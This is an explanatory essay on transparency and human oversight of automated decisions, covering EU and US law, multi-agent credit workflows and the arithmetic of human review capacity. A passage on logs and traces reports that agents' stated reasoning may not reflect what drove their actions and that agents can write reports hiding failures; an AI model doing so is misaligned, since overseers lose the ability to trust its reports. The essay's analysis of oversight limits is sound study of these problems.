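# Transparency for human oversight of automated decisions, and whether it works at machine scale

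## Automated decisions, overseers and what each needs to see

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person or a system, or that a person makes largely by following software. Banks refuse loans this way, welfare offices sort claimants, and online platforms take down posts. Lawmakers in Europe and elsewhere expect people to oversee the more important decisions. To do this, overseers need records of what the software did and explanations of why, in a form they can read in the time available. Transparency here means supplying that information. This gets harder as software makes more decisions, and harder still when programs exchange messages faster than anyone can read them.

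In 2023 the Berlin data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 over one customer's credit card application. According to the law firm MTR Legal's *Bank must pay fine due to GDPR violation*, the bank had asked for the applicant's occupation, income and personal details. An algorithm used these and other data to reject his application, and the bank gave no reasons. He had a regular high income and a good credit rating, so he asked why. The bank answered with a general description of its scoring procedure, and according to MTR Legal's *Bank fined for GDPR breach*, he still could not tell which facts had counted against him. Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), names the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making* quotes the commissioner, Meike Kamp: "Those affected must be able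 to understand the automated decision."

Two years later much the same thing happened in Hamburg. In its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the city's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company. Its software had refused several customers with good credit, and the company had not properly answered their requests for reasons.

### Three readers of one record

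The form for such an application arrives with a time stamp, and software adds data that the applicant did not enter, such as a record from a credit reference agency. A model turns all of it into a score, a rule compares the score with a cut-off, and the bank sends a refusal. A careful bank keeps all these items, along with the model version used.

The applicant mainly wants to know what decided his own case, so that he can do something about it. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the Hamburg commissioner's annual report, distinguishes two things the company had to give its customers: an intelligible account of the system's criteria when it collected their data, and, on request, the decisive factors in the individual decision. A customer needs those factors to sensibly ask for a human review, put his own side or contest the outcome. American law has a similar rationale. According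 to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2022-03* (2022), a refused borrower who learns the specific reasons can try to improve his credit standing, or correct a mistake if the lender relied on bad information.

To give a reason in this sense, a lender must name the factor but need not describe how or why it hurt the application, according to CFPB staff in *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*. "Length of employment" would be enough. That is much less than an explanation, though it may allow someone to spot a wrong date.

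Such a letter would not help the engineer who maintains the system. She needs the exact inputs, the model version and the intermediate score so that she can rerun the case and check whether the result is the same. She also needs to know when the software receives a case it wasn't built to handle. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives the example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) of a welfare system that finds income records that conflict with the income a claimant declared. The system should then alert a person and, where necessary, hand over the case. A bank's software can encounter the same conflict, and the engineer will want to know if it produces a score anyway.

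Regulators ask about conduct, such as whether a bank told applicants what it had to, whether anyone there could have changed the outcome, and who was in charge of which step. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of open research problems, argues that records cannot support regulatory oversight or the assignment of liability unless they establish who controlled each part of a workflow, what evidence was available and when someone could have intervened. Britain's data protection regulator wants organisations to keep records and capture the rationale for decisions, according to the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a joint paper by four UK regulators.

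One document will not serve all three readers. Applicants couldn't understand the engineer's file, which may also contain trade secrets, and an engineer couldn't use the applicant's letter for debugging. The Hamburg company and the regulator together drafted wording for refusals that applicants could follow and that still protected the company's legitimate secrets. HmbBfDI adds that companies must keep resources ready to explain individual cases to the people concerned. This is a modest demand at a hundred refusals a month but a much larger one at a hundred thousand.

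### Oversight before, during and after

EDPS uses "human oversight" to mean the active involvement of at least one person who monitors an automated system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The person can do this before, while or after decisions go out. A credit officer might read each proposed refusal and approve it or hold it back. Someone might instead monitor refusals as the system sends them and halt them if, say, the refusal rate has doubled since the morning. Someone might also review a finished case after a complaint or as part of an audit.

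Approval can prevent harm in every case, but it requires someone's attention each time. Monitoring requires less attention but lets some bad decisions through before anyone reacts. Review can only correct decisions later. EDPS considers oversight of the running system the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. That ranking is debatable for credit cards. A bank can reverse a wrongful refusal a month later, though in the meantime the applicant will have been unable to book many hotels or rental cars, which is a nuisance and sometimes worse. The case for stepping in early is stronger when the harm can't be reversed, as when a system deletes a database that has no backup.

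Drawing on work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight: the system must offer a means of intervening, and the overseer must have the relevant information, have real authority to override the system, and intend to do the job properly. Transparency supplies the information but not the authority. For example, the external advisory group that the English exams regulator Ofqual set up in 2020 for its grading algorithm had no authority to change how Ofqual applied it. Transparency also doesn't cure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

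### Logs, traces and explanations

People use the terms "log", "trace" and "explanation" loosely. Here, a log is the stored record of what a system received, did and sent, with times. A trace is an account, shown to a person, of an AI agent's steps and often its stated reasoning. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it plans, acts through software tools and observes the result. An explanation tells a person why a system reached a particular decision.

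Suppose the log for the refused credit card is perfect, with the income, the occupation, the credit reference entry, a score of 0.41, a cut-off of 0.45 and the time of refusal to the millisecond. An auditor can use it to establish exactly what happened, but not to tell the applicant why he scored 0.41 or whether he would have been approved with a different occupation. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction between visibility, or information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and explainability, which concerns why a system generated a particular output.

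The problem gets worse when a decision takes many steps. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe three ways that tracing a cause can fail. The record may have gaps, it may be complete but nobody can identify the step that mattered, or there may be no such step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. They treat the first two as problems for better record-keeping to solve. That seems optimistic for the second, since the record is already complete and what it lacks is analysis.

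An agent's trace includes its stated reasoning, which reads like an explanation. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this reasoning may not reflect what drove the agent's actions, and that agents can produce reports that conceal failures. Reid and colleagues accept that the mismatch between reasoning and actions is well established, but still rate traces among the best tools available because the model does use that text to work through its response. Explanations written for people are easier to read than logs, but they can be wrong, or right only about routine cases. The EDPS cautions that a coherent explanation can make a flawed model seem more credible than it is.

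### Five jobs

Overseers and affected people use transparency for at least five purposes, and these differ in how much material they need and how soon.

1. Explaining one decision to the person affected. The applicant needs the factors that decided his case, in words he can act on. One file is enough, and there is some time: a company normally has a month to answer a request under the GDPR.

2. Letting someone stop a harmful action. The overseer needs a warning while the action is still under way, and a working way to halt it. A full and accurate account that arrives an hour late is worthless for this purpose.

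3. Estimating how often a system errs. This takes a sample of decisions and an independent judgement of what the right answer would have been. Credit makes it awkward. A bank finds out which accepted customers fail to pay, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have paid. Counting complaints will not fill the gap, because most people who receive an unexplained refusal have no way of knowing that it was a mistake.

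4. Reconstructing an incident. Investigators need the whole sequence, often from several systems. For incidents involving agents, Carson Ezell and colleagues specified in 2025 the logs, system documentation, access and tool information that an investigation requires, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recounts. The work can take weeks, but only if somebody stored the material at the time.

5. Revealing patterns across many decisions. Ofqual's algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds fared disproportionately badly. No student could have seen that in her own results. Chan and colleagues make the same point about hiring agents, whose worst biases may become apparent only when someone looks at many companies together.

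Doing one of these jobs well doesn't mean doing the others well. Even if the Berlin bank had kept perfect logs for incident investigations, it would still have failed its customer. A bank could also send every refused applicant a clear letter without knowing its own error rate.

### The same application in several hands

So far one bank has held the whole record, but that changes when agents from different firms share the work. An agent repeats its loop of planning, acting and observing many times, and it may pass a task or information to another agent, which engineers call a handoff. Several agents can already work on one case inside a single company. DRCF cites the insurer Allianz, which uses seven specialised agents to process one claim for spoiled food. The same paper sketches a retailer's shopping assistant that might offer credit and connects to credit reference agencies, payment processors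 and insurers.

Suppose our applicant asks a personal assistant agent to get him a credit card. The agent applies to the bank. The bank's intake agent sends his pay documents to an income-checking firm, requests his file from a credit reference agency and forwards the results to a scoring firm, so five organisations each hold part of the decision.

| Organisation | In its log | Absent from its log |
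|---|---|---|
| Assistant's provider | The applicant's request, the data sent, the refusal | Every check in between |
| Bank | The application as received, handoffs out and back | What the applicant asked his assistant to do, how the outside firms worked |
| Income-checking firm | The documents and the figure it returned | What the bank did with the figure |
| Credit reference agency | The query and the file it supplied | The score and the outcome |
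| Scoring firm | The inputs it received and the score | Where each input came from |

Suppose the income-checking firm returns "income: 3,400", meaning euros per month after tax, and the scoring firm's agent treats it as a yearly figure. The application fails. Every log is accurate, and the bank's engineer gets the same result each time she reruns the scoring. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of failure, in which two organisations use the same field name with different meanings and each agent keeps running normally. A specific reason would help here, because a well-paid man who reads "insufficient income" at least knows what to dispute, while a general description of the scoring method would leave the error hidden.

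An investigator could try to join the logs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every exchange between agents be logged with the identities of the calling and receiving agents, the task, the authorisation, the time, the outcome and a number shared by all entries for the same piece of work. The investigator could then match the five records, provided that all five firms used the same number, kept their entries and agreed to hand them over. The logs are not joined by default. Reid and colleagues observe that each organisation's logs and monitoring stay on its own side of the boundary, and Chan and colleagues note that an outside supplier generally knows only about the outputs that concern its own service. The recommended entry also has no field for a reason, and none of its fields would settle what "income" meant.

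Responsibility is scattered along with the records, which DRCF calls the "many hands problem". *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes testing whether someone can follow the same delegated action through authorisation, execution, evidence, intervention and remedy, or whether it gets lost among separate logs, policy pages and support queues. The five-firm credit card example would probably fail this test today, though it is also partly a forecast. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents to one another, and customer-facing systems mostly made simple handoffs with the full original context attached. However, consumers' own agents were beginning to use company services, whether or not the companies had planned for them.

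Speed makes the division worse. A person applies for credit, compares offers, accepts terms and shares documents one step at a time, and can stop between steps. An agent can take these steps almost simultaneously, and DRCF worries that the user never experiences them as separate decisions. Chan and colleagues warn more generally that agents may take several consequential actions in quick succession before a human notices.

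The volume of activity would make oversight difficult even if everything slowed down. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an overseer following a single agent would have to keep up with its reasoning, its plans, the tools it selects, the instructions it gives them, its exchanges with other components, and its outputs. Each additional agent adds its own stream of activity, as well as messages between agents. Asking a person to approve every step does not solve this, because people stop reading requests closely when they face a long series of them.

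Even after someone notices a problem, the bank cannot simply undo everything. Reid and colleagues point out that when an agent has sent the applicant's data to another company, the sender cannot reverse the transfer alone. It has to rely on the other company's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or the courts, all of which work at the speed of people or legal proceedings.

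## What laws require to be explained, recorded and reviewed

The Berlin and Hamburg fines rest on a few articles of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Its typical case is one organisation deciding about one person. Newer laws add duties towards overseers and regulators. The most important are the EU's AI Act, whose central parts do not apply until December 2027, and a Colorado statute due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Apart from one narrow rule on biometric identification, none of these laws sets how many decisions a person must look at.

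### What an affected person can demand

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR set out what an organisation must tell people at the outset. Article 13 applies when it collects data from them directly, and Article 14 when the data come from elsewhere, such as a credit reference agency. Article 15 lets people ask for information later. If the organisation makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, all three articles require it to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for the person.

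Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. People have a right not to be subject to such decisions, but the exceptions are large. An organisation may make them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

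In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed much of a gap in the rules on decisions made "solely" by automated means. Until then, a credit agency could argue that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision, while the lender could point to an employee who had signed off on it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that automated scoring is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on the score to make, carry out or end a contract. The agency therefore cannot leave all the explaining to the lender.

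SCHUFA left open how much a company has to explain. The question reached the CJEU after a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that this was not enough. The decision became final, but the company supplied nothing more and the Vienna city authorities declined to enforce it.

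CK sued again, and the next court asked an expert what the company should hand over. The expert said CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The company should also list the scores that the same calculation rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

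The CJEU instead reasoned from the purpose of an explanation. People need it to put their side and contest the decision, so they must be able to understand it. The company must describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, and the person must be able to tell which of her data it used. (The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which is missing from the matching paragraph of the English judgment.) The complexity of the process does not excuse the company from this duty. It cannot simply provide a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. By the same reasoning, sending a customer an AI agent's full trace, which describes every step, would not satisfy the duty.

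The court suggested that the requirement might be satisfied by telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result. In the earlier example, where the applicant scored 0.41 against a cut-off of 0.45, the bank could tell him what income would have raised his score to the cut-off. This would be more useful to him than a formula, and it would quickly expose a mistake such as monthly pay read as a yearly figure.

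Such an answer mentions only the changes the bank chooses, though many others would also have changed the decision. The applicant cannot check the answer. The expert's list would have let CK test whether the company was telling the truth, but the court did not adopt it. CK can see her own data under a separate part of Article 15 and have mistakes in it corrected under Article 16. The company must also explain why its actual result differed from the score it sent her, but it is largely up to authorities and courts to verify the scoring method.

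Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This seems a sensible compromise for one customer, but it is slow. More than five years passed between the first Austrian decision and the CJEU's ruling in a dispute over a €10 phone contract. An authority could not weigh thousands of such files one by one, although a ruling on one scoring model would presumably settle many later disputes about the same model.

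### Records and oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it, such as a bank that buys scoring software. Most of the duties discussed here apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that fall into this category, including credit scoring, hiring and parts of education. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices, and an AI safety component in one of these products can also count as high-risk.

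Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how the system runs. It does not require the log to contain a reason that a customer could understand. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The provider must also supply instructions, intended for engineers and overseers, that cover the system's accuracy, its known limits, the oversight measures and how to read the logs.

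*Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret the output and stay alert to automation bias. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and halt the system with a stop button or something similar, according to the copy of the article published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. According to *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory text published by Mishcon de Reya, the provider should identify suitable measures before the system goes on sale, including, where appropriate, constraints that the system cannot override.

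A provider designing oversight before sale doesn't know whether the customer will run a hundred cases a day or a million, or how many people it will assign to them. Staffing is left to the deployer, who, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. They must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum number of overseers.

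Regulators can ask for more information. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, strengthened the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. For the systems it supervises, which include AI in the largest online platforms, the Office may order companies to give it access and explanations and to preserve data. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the authorities that supervise the market. These powers are well suited to investigating incidents or patterns, but less suited to stopping a harmful action, because an official first has to know that there is something to ask about.

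### The new dates, and whether Article 86 moved

The 2026 regulation also postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, a European bank whose software refuses an applicant credit must give the applicant an explanation under the GDPR, but the AI Act does not yet require the bank to keep six months of logs. Banking rules may well require it to keep records anyway.

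Systems already on the EU market before the new date must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from a deployer that bases a decision on an AI system's output. The right covers most of the systems listed in Annex III, and applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the article's text on RGPD's page *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right is broader than the GDPR's in one respect, because the decision need not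 be solely automated. It would cover a loan officer's decision to refuse an application after reading a system's score, even if the officer had considered the application carefully.

Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, which applies that date to everything except a list of provisions that does not include Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* likewise notes that dates the amending regulation did not specifically address are unchanged.

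However, it is doubtful how far applicants can rely on the right before December 2027. The main rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Section 1, which was postponed, so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. It could add that the reprieve for older systems covers the whole Act, including Article 86. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", that this list is already in force, and that lawmakers could easily have postponed the right if they had wanted to. The bank seems to have the stronger argument on older systems and the applicant a fair case on the rest, but only a court can settle the question.

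Even then, the Article 86 right to an explanation may add little for purely automated decisions. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* notes that people cannot use it where other EU law already provides one, and an opinion piece for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it remains secondary to the GDPR's equivalent. Consumer groups are more hopeful. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for explanations good enough for people to challenge a decision effectively, which is close to what the CJEU required for CK. Article 86 adds more for decisions in which a human takes part.

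### Colorado, California and Britain

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces a broader AI law that the state repealed before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it. It covers decisions about lending, jobs, housing, insurance, health care, education and essential public services. It applies even if the software does not decide alone, as long as its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so the law avoids the trouble that the word "solely" has caused in Europe.

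A company must give notice before it uses such software, but a prominent public notice or link is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has thirty days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and the part the software played. It must also explain how to ask for the system's name and version and the types and sources of personal data, how to correct wrong data, and how to request human review. For at least three years after the decision, the company must keep the records reasonably necessary to show compliance. The statute gives version numbers and change logs as examples, but does not expressly require companies to keep each case's inputs and score, which an engineer would need to rerun the case.

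Read literally, the law does not require the thirty-day letter to give the factors that decided the case. "An automated score contributed to our decision to refuse your application" might be enough, which is close to the general answer that cost the Berlin bank €300,000. This matters less for credit, because federal law separately requires specific reasons. The state's attorney general must also adopt rules on the content of these letters by 1 January 2027, and those rules could require the deciding factors in letters about jobs and housing. Companies can withhold trade secrets more easily than in Europe. They must tell the consumer that they have done so, but they need not show the secrets to a court first.

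Colorado's definition of human review is better than most. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. She must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output, which may be more than the consumer is entitled to see. But the company owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the definitions section does not explain that phrase. A company that makes a huge number of decisions at little cost each could plausibly argue that reviewing all the contested ones is unreasonable. The protection would then weaken as companies used the software for more decisions. The attorney general's rules could prevent this, for instance by tying the phrase to the harm done to the consumer. Consumers cannot sue under the law themselves.

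California's privacy regulator completed its rules in September 2025, and businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must give notice, explain the logic on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The rules apply where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside them, a business must involve a person who knows how to interpret the output, examines it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the result, so routine approval without review is not enough.

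Britain loosened its law with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the UK version of Article 22 with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone on most legal grounds, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must still inform people, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, so British companies, like Californian ones, will have to work out what "meaningful" requires.

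The EU may partly follow Britain. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which organisations may decide by software alone. The proposed text would clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The July 2026 regulation on AI came from the same package of proposals but left Article 22 unchanged.

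### Which duties grow with volume

Some of these duties apply once to a whole system, while others recur with each decision or complaint. This difference determines which of an organisation's costs rise when its software goes from making a thousand decisions a day to a million.

| Duty | What triggers it | What grows with volume |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice (GDPR, Colorado) | Collecting data or using the system | Very little; one text can serve everyone |
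| Instructions for deployers (AI Act, Article 13) | Supplying the system | Nothing |
| Logs (AI Act, Articles 12 and 26) | Each recorded event | Storage |
| Explanation on request (GDPR, Article 15; AI Act, Article 86) | A request about a decision | Explanations, which software can draft |
| Description within 30 days (Colorado) | Each adverse outcome | Letters, which software can send |
| Human intervention or review (GDPR, Article 22; Colorado) | A request from the person | Staff time, limited in Colorado to what is commercially reasonable |
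| General human oversight (AI Act, Articles 14 and 26) | Using the system | Unspecified |
| Two-person check (AI Act, Article 14) | Each biometric match the deployer acts on | Staff time, twice for every match |

Logs, notices and letters are easy to produce in large numbers. A computer can even work out, for each refused applicant, which change in his data would have altered the result, so the kind of explanation the CJEU favours is one of the easier duties to meet at scale. Human review is more expensive, and Europe and Colorado both limit it by requiring it only when someone asks. Most people don't ask, and a vague letter makes them less likely to, so a poor explanation also saves the company money on review.

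The exception is the two-person check for remote biometric identification systems. According to RGPD's *Human oversight*, deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. People must therefore review every match before it is used, so the number of staff limits how many matches a deployer can act on. But national or EU law can waive the check where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which presumably produce many of the matches.

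For everything else, the AI Act requires oversight to be effective but doesn't specify how much is needed. There is a reasonable case for this, since a fixed review rate of, say, 5 per cent of decisions would be far too low for a system that refuses asylum and needlessly high for one that sorts routine invoices. A fixed rate would also encourage companies to meet it by having people skim. Rules on algorithmic trading avoid part of the problem by requiring real-time monitoring and a means of cancelling orders, but signs of danger are clearer in financial markets than in welfare offices.

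If the law sets no number, much depends on how authorities test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. Suppose one overseer is responsible for 20,000 automated decisions a day. An inspector using a checklist would pass the system after finding a trained employee, a screen that displays the reasons and a working stop button. If the inspector instead inserted fifty known errors into a day's work and counted how many the overseer caught, the system would probably fail. The wording of Article 14 allows either method. The word "effectively" supports using the experiment, but its cost is a reason to choose the checklist, especially for authorities with many systems to inspect and few staff.

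### Agents under laws written without them

The AI Act does not define an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, consider this deliberate, because lawmakers wanted a definition of AI systems that they would not have to update for every new design. Agents meet every element of that definition, including "varying levels of autonomy". The July 2026 amendments added the words "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess whether systems conform to the Act.

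Under this approach, an agent's risk level depends on what it does. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. A customer service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds generally isn't, but Nannini and colleagues say it becomes high-risk if a company integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. The provider's basic task is therefore to list every outside action the agent can take, every data flow and connected system, and everyone the agent may affect.

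The main argument for relying on general duties is that they apply however a system is built. A bank is still bound by the GDPR if six agents refuse a customer instead of one model, and a provider is still bound by Article 14 of the AI Act if nobody has written a standard for its design. General duties may even have strict results. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, companies will not be allowed to put such agents on the EU market once the high-risk rules apply.

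The objection is that a general duty does not specify what to build. European standards bodies are drafting a standard for logging, transparency and human oversight under Articles 12 to 14, but in early 2026 it had not gone out for public comment and its text was confidential. The AI Office had published no guidance on agents. Nannini and colleagues cite a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Providers of systems with several interacting agents therefore have no agreed, tested way to decide such things as how many agents one person can supervise or which handoffs that person needs to see. Anyone drafting such a method would need evidence that it works, and a finished standard could easily describe a procedure that nobody has tried at full volume.

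Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the problem goes deeper than missing standards. They say the Act rests on three assumptions that suit ordinary software but hold less well for agents: that a system has a definable boundary when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides cleanly between provider and deployer. The oversight provisions also fit poorly with systems that companies buy because they run with little human attention.

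Many agents fall outside the high-risk rules. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. Anthropic later added a second agent as "CEO". This version did better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Running a shop is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III, so Articles 12 to 14 would not require anyone to log what the two agents told each other or to watch them. The damage was trivial in this case, but the articles would also not cover a pair of agents ordering a factory's supplies, whose mistakes might be more serious.

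When the credit card application passed through five firms, the SCHUFA ruling would have let the applicant demand an explanation from the scoring firm as well as from the bank, if the bank drew strongly on the score. It is less clear that he could demand one from the income-checking firm, because it supplied a figure and no assessment of him. He could still trace the misread salary by asking each firm that controls his data where it got them. Each firm normally has a month to answer, so the search could take four months if he had to ask them one after another. He would also have to know that these firms existed.

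Under the AI Act, the bank would have to keep only the logs under its control. Article 25 requires a provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the suppliers of its components on the information and technical access it needs, and in 2026 the European Union made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule for chains, and it could help if the contracts are specific. But it works one contract at a time, and a company whose agent only answers a query from the bank's agent may not count as a supplier of a component. Colorado's law also relies on developers passing information to deployers, and a company has to give the consumer details about the system only to the extent that the developer has supplied them.

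None of these laws requires the five firms to use a common case number, keep their records for the same length of time or appoint one person to follow the application throughout. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that more disclosure by providers would fix this, because responsibility itself is divided. That may be too pessimistic for this example. A rule that made the bank answerable for the whole chain would give it a strong reason to demand linked records from the other firms, though it would still need people with enough time to read them. The CJEU's insistence on the procedure "actually applied" already points towards such a rule.

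## Calculating how much machine traffic people can review

The laws don't specify how many decisions a person must look at, so this section estimates how many a person could. It uses a hypothetical network of a million AI agents, each sending one 100-word message a minute, day and night, for a total of 1.44 billion messages a day. These are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Reading everything

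A person who reads 250 words a minute can read two and a half of these messages a minute, or 1,200 in an eight-hour day without breaks. Reading all the traffic would take 1.2 million people working seven days a week, which is more than the number of agents. If they worked five days a week, it would take 1.68 million.

The assumed speed is slightly above the measured average. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. *Does reading speed matter?* reports that most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and that no laboratory has confirmed a speed above 800 with comprehension. Even if every reader read 800 words a minute all day, the network would need 375,000 readers.

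Checking a message also takes more work than reading it. If a message gives someone's income as 3,400, the reviewer has to open the pay documents to verify it. At two minutes per message, the network would need six million reviewers. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on overloaded review, Naito (2026) writes the condition for reviewing every item properly as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs, and C is the reviewers' available time. Dividing C by L gives the review capacity, the number of items that the available reviewers can examine properly in a given period.

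An organisation can always appear to satisfy this condition by reducing L, which means its reviewers skim. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, which are on average less likely to be valid.

Reading every message in time would be the surest way to stop harmful actions, but there are too many messages for people to do this. The volume is less of a problem for some other oversight tasks. Staff explaining a decision need only the messages about that case, so their workload depends on how many people ask for explanations. If one message in 100,000 led to a request and each answer took half an hour, 900 people could handle all the requests. Incident investigators need the messages to have been kept, and a day's traffic stored as plain text would take up less than a terabyte, which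 fits on an ordinary hard drive.

### When the backlog grows

If the network hires 1 million readers instead of 1.2 million, they fall behind by 240 million messages a day. After thirty days the backlog is 7.2 billion, and a new message waits six days if they read in order of arrival. In general, the backlog grows without limit unless arrivals per hour stay below the number of reviewers multiplied by the number of items each can review per hour.

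In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) apply standard queueing theory to people who review AI output. In their model, work must arrive at a strictly lower average rate than reviewers can handle. A team whose capacity exactly equals the average load still falls behind, because work arrives unevenly and reviewers cannot save idle time for busier periods.

Waits become long well before that point. For a team that works as a single unit on randomly arriving tasks, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives:

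average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. Suppose one reader needs 24 seconds per message on average, and c is 1. A message waits an average of 24 seconds if she is busy half the time, 3.6 minutes if she is busy 90 per cent of the time, and about 40 minutes at 99 per cent. If a few messages take very long, so that c is 3, the average wait at 99 per cent rises to 3.3 hours. Thousands of readers sharing one queue would have much shorter waits at the same load. The formula therefore matters most for small groups of specialists who get the difficult cases from everyone else, and Bartolucci and Vivo think these groups are often the real bottleneck.

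They also find that when a reviewer has a backlog, the efficient response is to let more low- and medium-risk items through unread, because every minute she spends on one item delays all the others. Errors that get through can create more work later, which lengthens the queue again.

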